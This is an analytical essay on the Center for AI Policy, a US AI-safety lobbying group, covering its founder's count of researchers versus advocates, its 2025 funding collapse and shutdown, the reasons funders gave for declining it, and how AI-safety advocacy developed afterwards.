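The Center for AI Policy said at its launch that it wanted to pass meaningful legislation in "this policy window". Green-Lowe later complained that the movement had wasted the spring of 2023 because it lacked a concrete policy and a network of advocates. He was right about the network, but Jeff Alstott's licensing proposal was already circulating on Capitol Hill in April, the month Muehlhauser published his list. The movement lacked a public bill and an organisation willing to campaign for it.

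Those would probably not have been enough. Hawley and Blumenthal had a licensing framework by September 2023, but they did not turn it into a bill, even with CAIP lobbying for licensing. Research also helped create the opening for lobbying. Green-Lowe traced the alarm in Congress to warnings from Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. Politicians listened to Bengio because of his scientific reputation, which no lobbying group could have given him.

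### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe's main figure came from his own survey of people working on AI governance in the United States. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The totals include fractions because he counted some people as half-time and split managers and support staff between the two groups.

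He sorted people mainly by job title. He counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, although an analyst may spend her week briefing Senate aides and a communications director may spend it publicising academic papers. He left out government employees, professors without a link to a policy organisation, and people who worked on technical safety or recruitment. He also left out CAIP's ten staff, which raised the ratio, because he thought it very likely that all of them would soon need jobs in other fields.

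Other choices lowered it. He excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and 64 researchers at three British organisations whose work was relevant to the United States. He also tested what would happen if researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective per hour as professionals. The table shows his figures after these adjustments.

| Method of counting | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
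|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With an allowance for researchers' own advocacy | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
| With the same allowance, and CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 182.25 | 75.9 | 2.4 |
| Green-Lowe's count plus Epoch AI | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Green-Lowe's count plus Epoch AI and the British researchers | 288.5 | 55.75 | 5.2 |

Researchers outnumber advocates on every line, so the basic finding is probably sound, but Green-Lowe's confidence in a ratio between three and four is justified only for his own method. Readers cannot fully check his count from the posts because he did not publish his list of people, many of whom preferred to keep a low profile. He offered to show the list to readers with a specific concern and said that anyone could repeat the exercise in a few hours.

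The ratio does not prove that the balance was wrong. Green-Lowe compared researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. He argued that a builder with 1,000 carpenters can use a full-time surveyor, but a builder with two cannot. The comparison assumes that researchers serve only the advocates in Washington, but AI companies, federal agencies, state legislators and foreign governments also use their work.

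Research and advocacy also overlap. After leaving CAIP, Larsen co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Its authors would have counted as researchers by job title, but one participant in the discussion of Green-Lowe's posts called it an advocacy document because it told a compelling story about the danger.

Green-Lowe had much less evidence about money. He wrote that most of the "hundreds of millions of dollars" donated to AI governance each year went to academic-style research. The only annual total he gave was more than $100 million for Open Philanthropy, and he did not divide it between research and advocacy. Staff counts are a poor substitute for spending figures because an experienced lobbyist may cost several times as much as a junior research fellow.

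### How CAIP ran out of money

CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year. Nearly all of it went on salaries and health insurance for ten people, with about 3 per cent for events and 2 per cent for the office. By May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for roughly five weeks. Green-Lowe asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for donations and warned that CAIP would otherwise lay off everyone at the end of the month. Funding a full year would have taken 160 donors giving $10,000 each.

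He said that funding had "suddenly dropped by over 50%" in 2025. The previous year, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. Finding each new employee had taken about 80 hours, while raising the money for that person's salary had taken only one, so he had treated recruitment as the main difficulty.

Eight funders then turned CAIP down:

- Open Philanthropy;
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors;
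- Macroscopic Ventures;
- the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks;
- Manifund, the website CAIP had used for its 2024 appeal;
- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Larsen's former employer;
- the blogger Scott Alexander;
- JueYan Zhang, another individual donor.

Five possible sources of funding remained, including the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a new Manifund appeal for a project on chemical and biological risks. Even generous funding from all five would barely have covered 2025, and much of it would have arrived after CAIP had run out of money.

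Green-Lowe denied that he had planned badly, arguing that money had seemed plentiful when he chose the size of the team. But CAIP reached its full staff in January 2025 with no guaranteed income, even though the Long-Term Future Fund had rejected it in March 2024 and its appeal that winter had struggled to reach even a minimum goal. He also saw no good way to shrink CAIP, which had only two lobbyists. He thought they needed the support of the policy, communications and organising staff. When he tried offering lower salaries in 2024, he said, the candidates had "serious and obvious problems".

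### What the funders told him

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest explanation, in an email that Green-Lowe published. It thought highly of CAIP's policy ideas and acknowledged some success in reaching policymakers. But it had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes" and found the lobbying record not strong enough, though better than expected. It saw CAIP's strengths as developing policy, educating officials and starting to build grassroots support, all of which an ordinary charity could do. It said it set an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups because political sensitivities and less favourable tax treatment made funding for them scarce. It added that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were too few donors to fund them all.

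Longview said that CAIP was doing good work but that its own donors could not afford to fund every promising opportunity in AI policy. A grant adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to not being a Washington insider and to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me".

One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might exterminate humanity, and that it would give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe cited three recent articles in which CAIP openly discussed existential risk, but the manager did not respond to them. Another manager, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, had a general feeling that political advocacy was unpromising and that CAIP was not getting the results he wanted.

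One large donor said it was trying to estimate how much good a law would do and how close a group had come to getting it passed. Green-Lowe could not see why this counted against CAIP, whose proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would do more good if they did. For example, a modest bill might have a 20 per cent chance of passing and do 1 unit of good, for an expected value of 0.2 units. A CAIP bill with a 1 per cent chance of passing that would do 30 units of good has an expected value of 0.3. But if its chance is really 0.5 per cent, its expected value is 0.15, less than the modest bill's. Nobody could measure such small chances, and the donor would also have to guess how much of any success to credit to CAIP.

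Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring systems so that applicants would know what to aim for. He had spent five years managing grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants earned set points for results such as enrolling clients in health insurance. One fund manager replied that he did not think "a single functional fund in the world" had formal criteria. That was wrong, since Green-Lowe could point to several. Another grantmaker made the better objection that if funders rewarded the number of congressional meetings, groups could book hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well, but that would require the kind of political judgement he thought the funders lacked.

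### Competing explanations

Some donors evidently had doubts about CAIP in particular, and Open Philanthropy said so. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post-mortem sympathetic to CAIP, lists hiring missteps among the internal causes of the shutdown, but also blames funders for setting an unreasonably high bar. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal warned of adverse selection, arguing that if every major funder has declined to support a group, a new donor should suspect that those funders know something it doesn't. Critics often want to remain anonymous, and funders have little to gain by publishing their reasons. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the decision if anyone had named people CAIP had offended or explained why its proposals were unrealistic, but nobody had.

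One reader suspected that Larsen's departure in early 2024 had mattered most, because funders knew and trusted him. Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and forecasting. Green-Lowe also thought CAIP would probably fail, but believed even a small chance of success was worth pursuing. When another reader argued that funders should not abandon a working organisation because one person had lost faith in it, Green-Lowe agreed that this was the most important part of the story.

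That is hard to reconcile with the main explanation in his series, that researchers on grantmaking teams favour other researchers. He counted nearly four people with academic-style backgrounds for every political expert at the main funders. The funders may well have found research easier to judge, but the refusals alone do not show bias. Informal procedures also did not always favour researchers. Apart Research, an AI safety research group, complained of limited engagement from Open Philanthropy and a lack of detailed feedback.

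Some funders refused because, as Green-Lowe reported, they no longer considered politics an effective way to make AI safer. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have shared this view, since it praised other advocacy groups and hired a politics specialist in April 2025, shortly after rejecting CAIP.

Fear of bad publicity is harder to assess. A commenter who works in government relations suggested that press coverage such as Politico's had made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work, but did not know whether this had affected CAIP's funders. Another thought that giving in to one or two hostile articles would be a serious mistake. Open Philanthropy's mention of "heightened sensitivities" fits the first commenter's suggestion, but the timing does not, because Politico published its investigations in October 2023 and February 2024 and CAIP still raised money easily for much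 of 2024.

Tax rules made every 501(c)(4) group more expensive to support, and they caused CAIP specific problems in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced limits on grants to such groups. A private donor had promised money to a new 501(c)(3) partner organisation, but delays at the tax agency held it up. These problems explain some of the missing money, but they don't explain the refusals based on CAIP's record, and ARI faced the same basic rules.

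A commenter also raised the suspicion that funders who had invested in AI companies, or whose friends had, would avoid groups that might slow those companies down. The commenter was not confident that this had affected CAIP, and noted that Jaan Tallinn had funded CAIP despite being an early investor in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic dated from 2021, so it cannot by itself explain why CAIP's income fell in 2025. None of the refusals that Green-Lowe published supports the theory, though a donor with this motive would be unlikely to state it in an email.

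### What remained of CAIP

By the time Green-Lowe published the last post in his series, he could no longer pay any staff, and CAIP had "ceased operations for now". He planned to keep the corporation and website and was willing to return full time if funding became available. CAIP's reported lobbying for that spring was close to the previous quarter's, so the lobbyists seem to have kept working almost until operations stopped.

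Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy* says CAIP kept its Policy Advocacy Network and a service for reviewing legislation, but the site's own checks rated the entry "unverifiable". Green-Lowe has since said he "led" CAIP and would consider a full-time job in recruitment. CAIP's relationships with congressional staff had depended on regular meetings, so a website could not have preserved them for long.

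### Advocacy after CAIP

ARI kept growing after CAIP closed, and its listed funders came to include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Donors were therefore still willing to pay for some lobbying, despite CAIP's closure. But Open Philanthropy's email suggests that it set aside limited money for advocacy and made CAIP compete for it with similar groups. Green-Lowe's broader complaint was that this share was too small, and ARI's growth does not show otherwise.

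The comparison doesn't show that CAIP's bluntness was to blame either. ARI also had better-connected leaders, founders who provided its first funding, and a broader programme, any of which could explain why it lasted. In 2026 it adopted much of CAIP's case for binding rules without losing its standing in Washington.

Green-Lowe had planned to have a bill and good relationships ready for an alarming incident, or "warning shot", and events in 2026 partly tested that plan. Anthropic's Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face were close to what he had described, and they came 10 to 14 months after CAIP stopped work. Members of Congress produced the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act without CAIP. Another year of funding, at $1.6 million, would have kept it operating until the release of the first, though not quite until the introduction of the second.

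Research and advocacy both contributed to the FRONTIER Act. The bill's private verifiers resemble the regulatory markets discussed in a 2023 paper that Green-Lowe would probably have considered several steps removed from any law. The bill also borrowed from California's SB 53, which passed only after the fight over SB 1047.

There is little evidence that the funders who rejected CAIP changed their minds because of the advocacy of 2025 and 2026. ARI's list does not show when Coefficient Giving began supporting the group, so the grant may reflect an older preference for ARI over CAIP. Much of the traceable new political money came from other sources, especially Anthropic and its employees, and went to Public First's network, which works partly through elections. An advocate later appealing for donations still complained that tens of millions of dollars were going to large 501(c)(3) organisations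 while political work was short of money, and that most AI safety funding passed through a handful of institutions.
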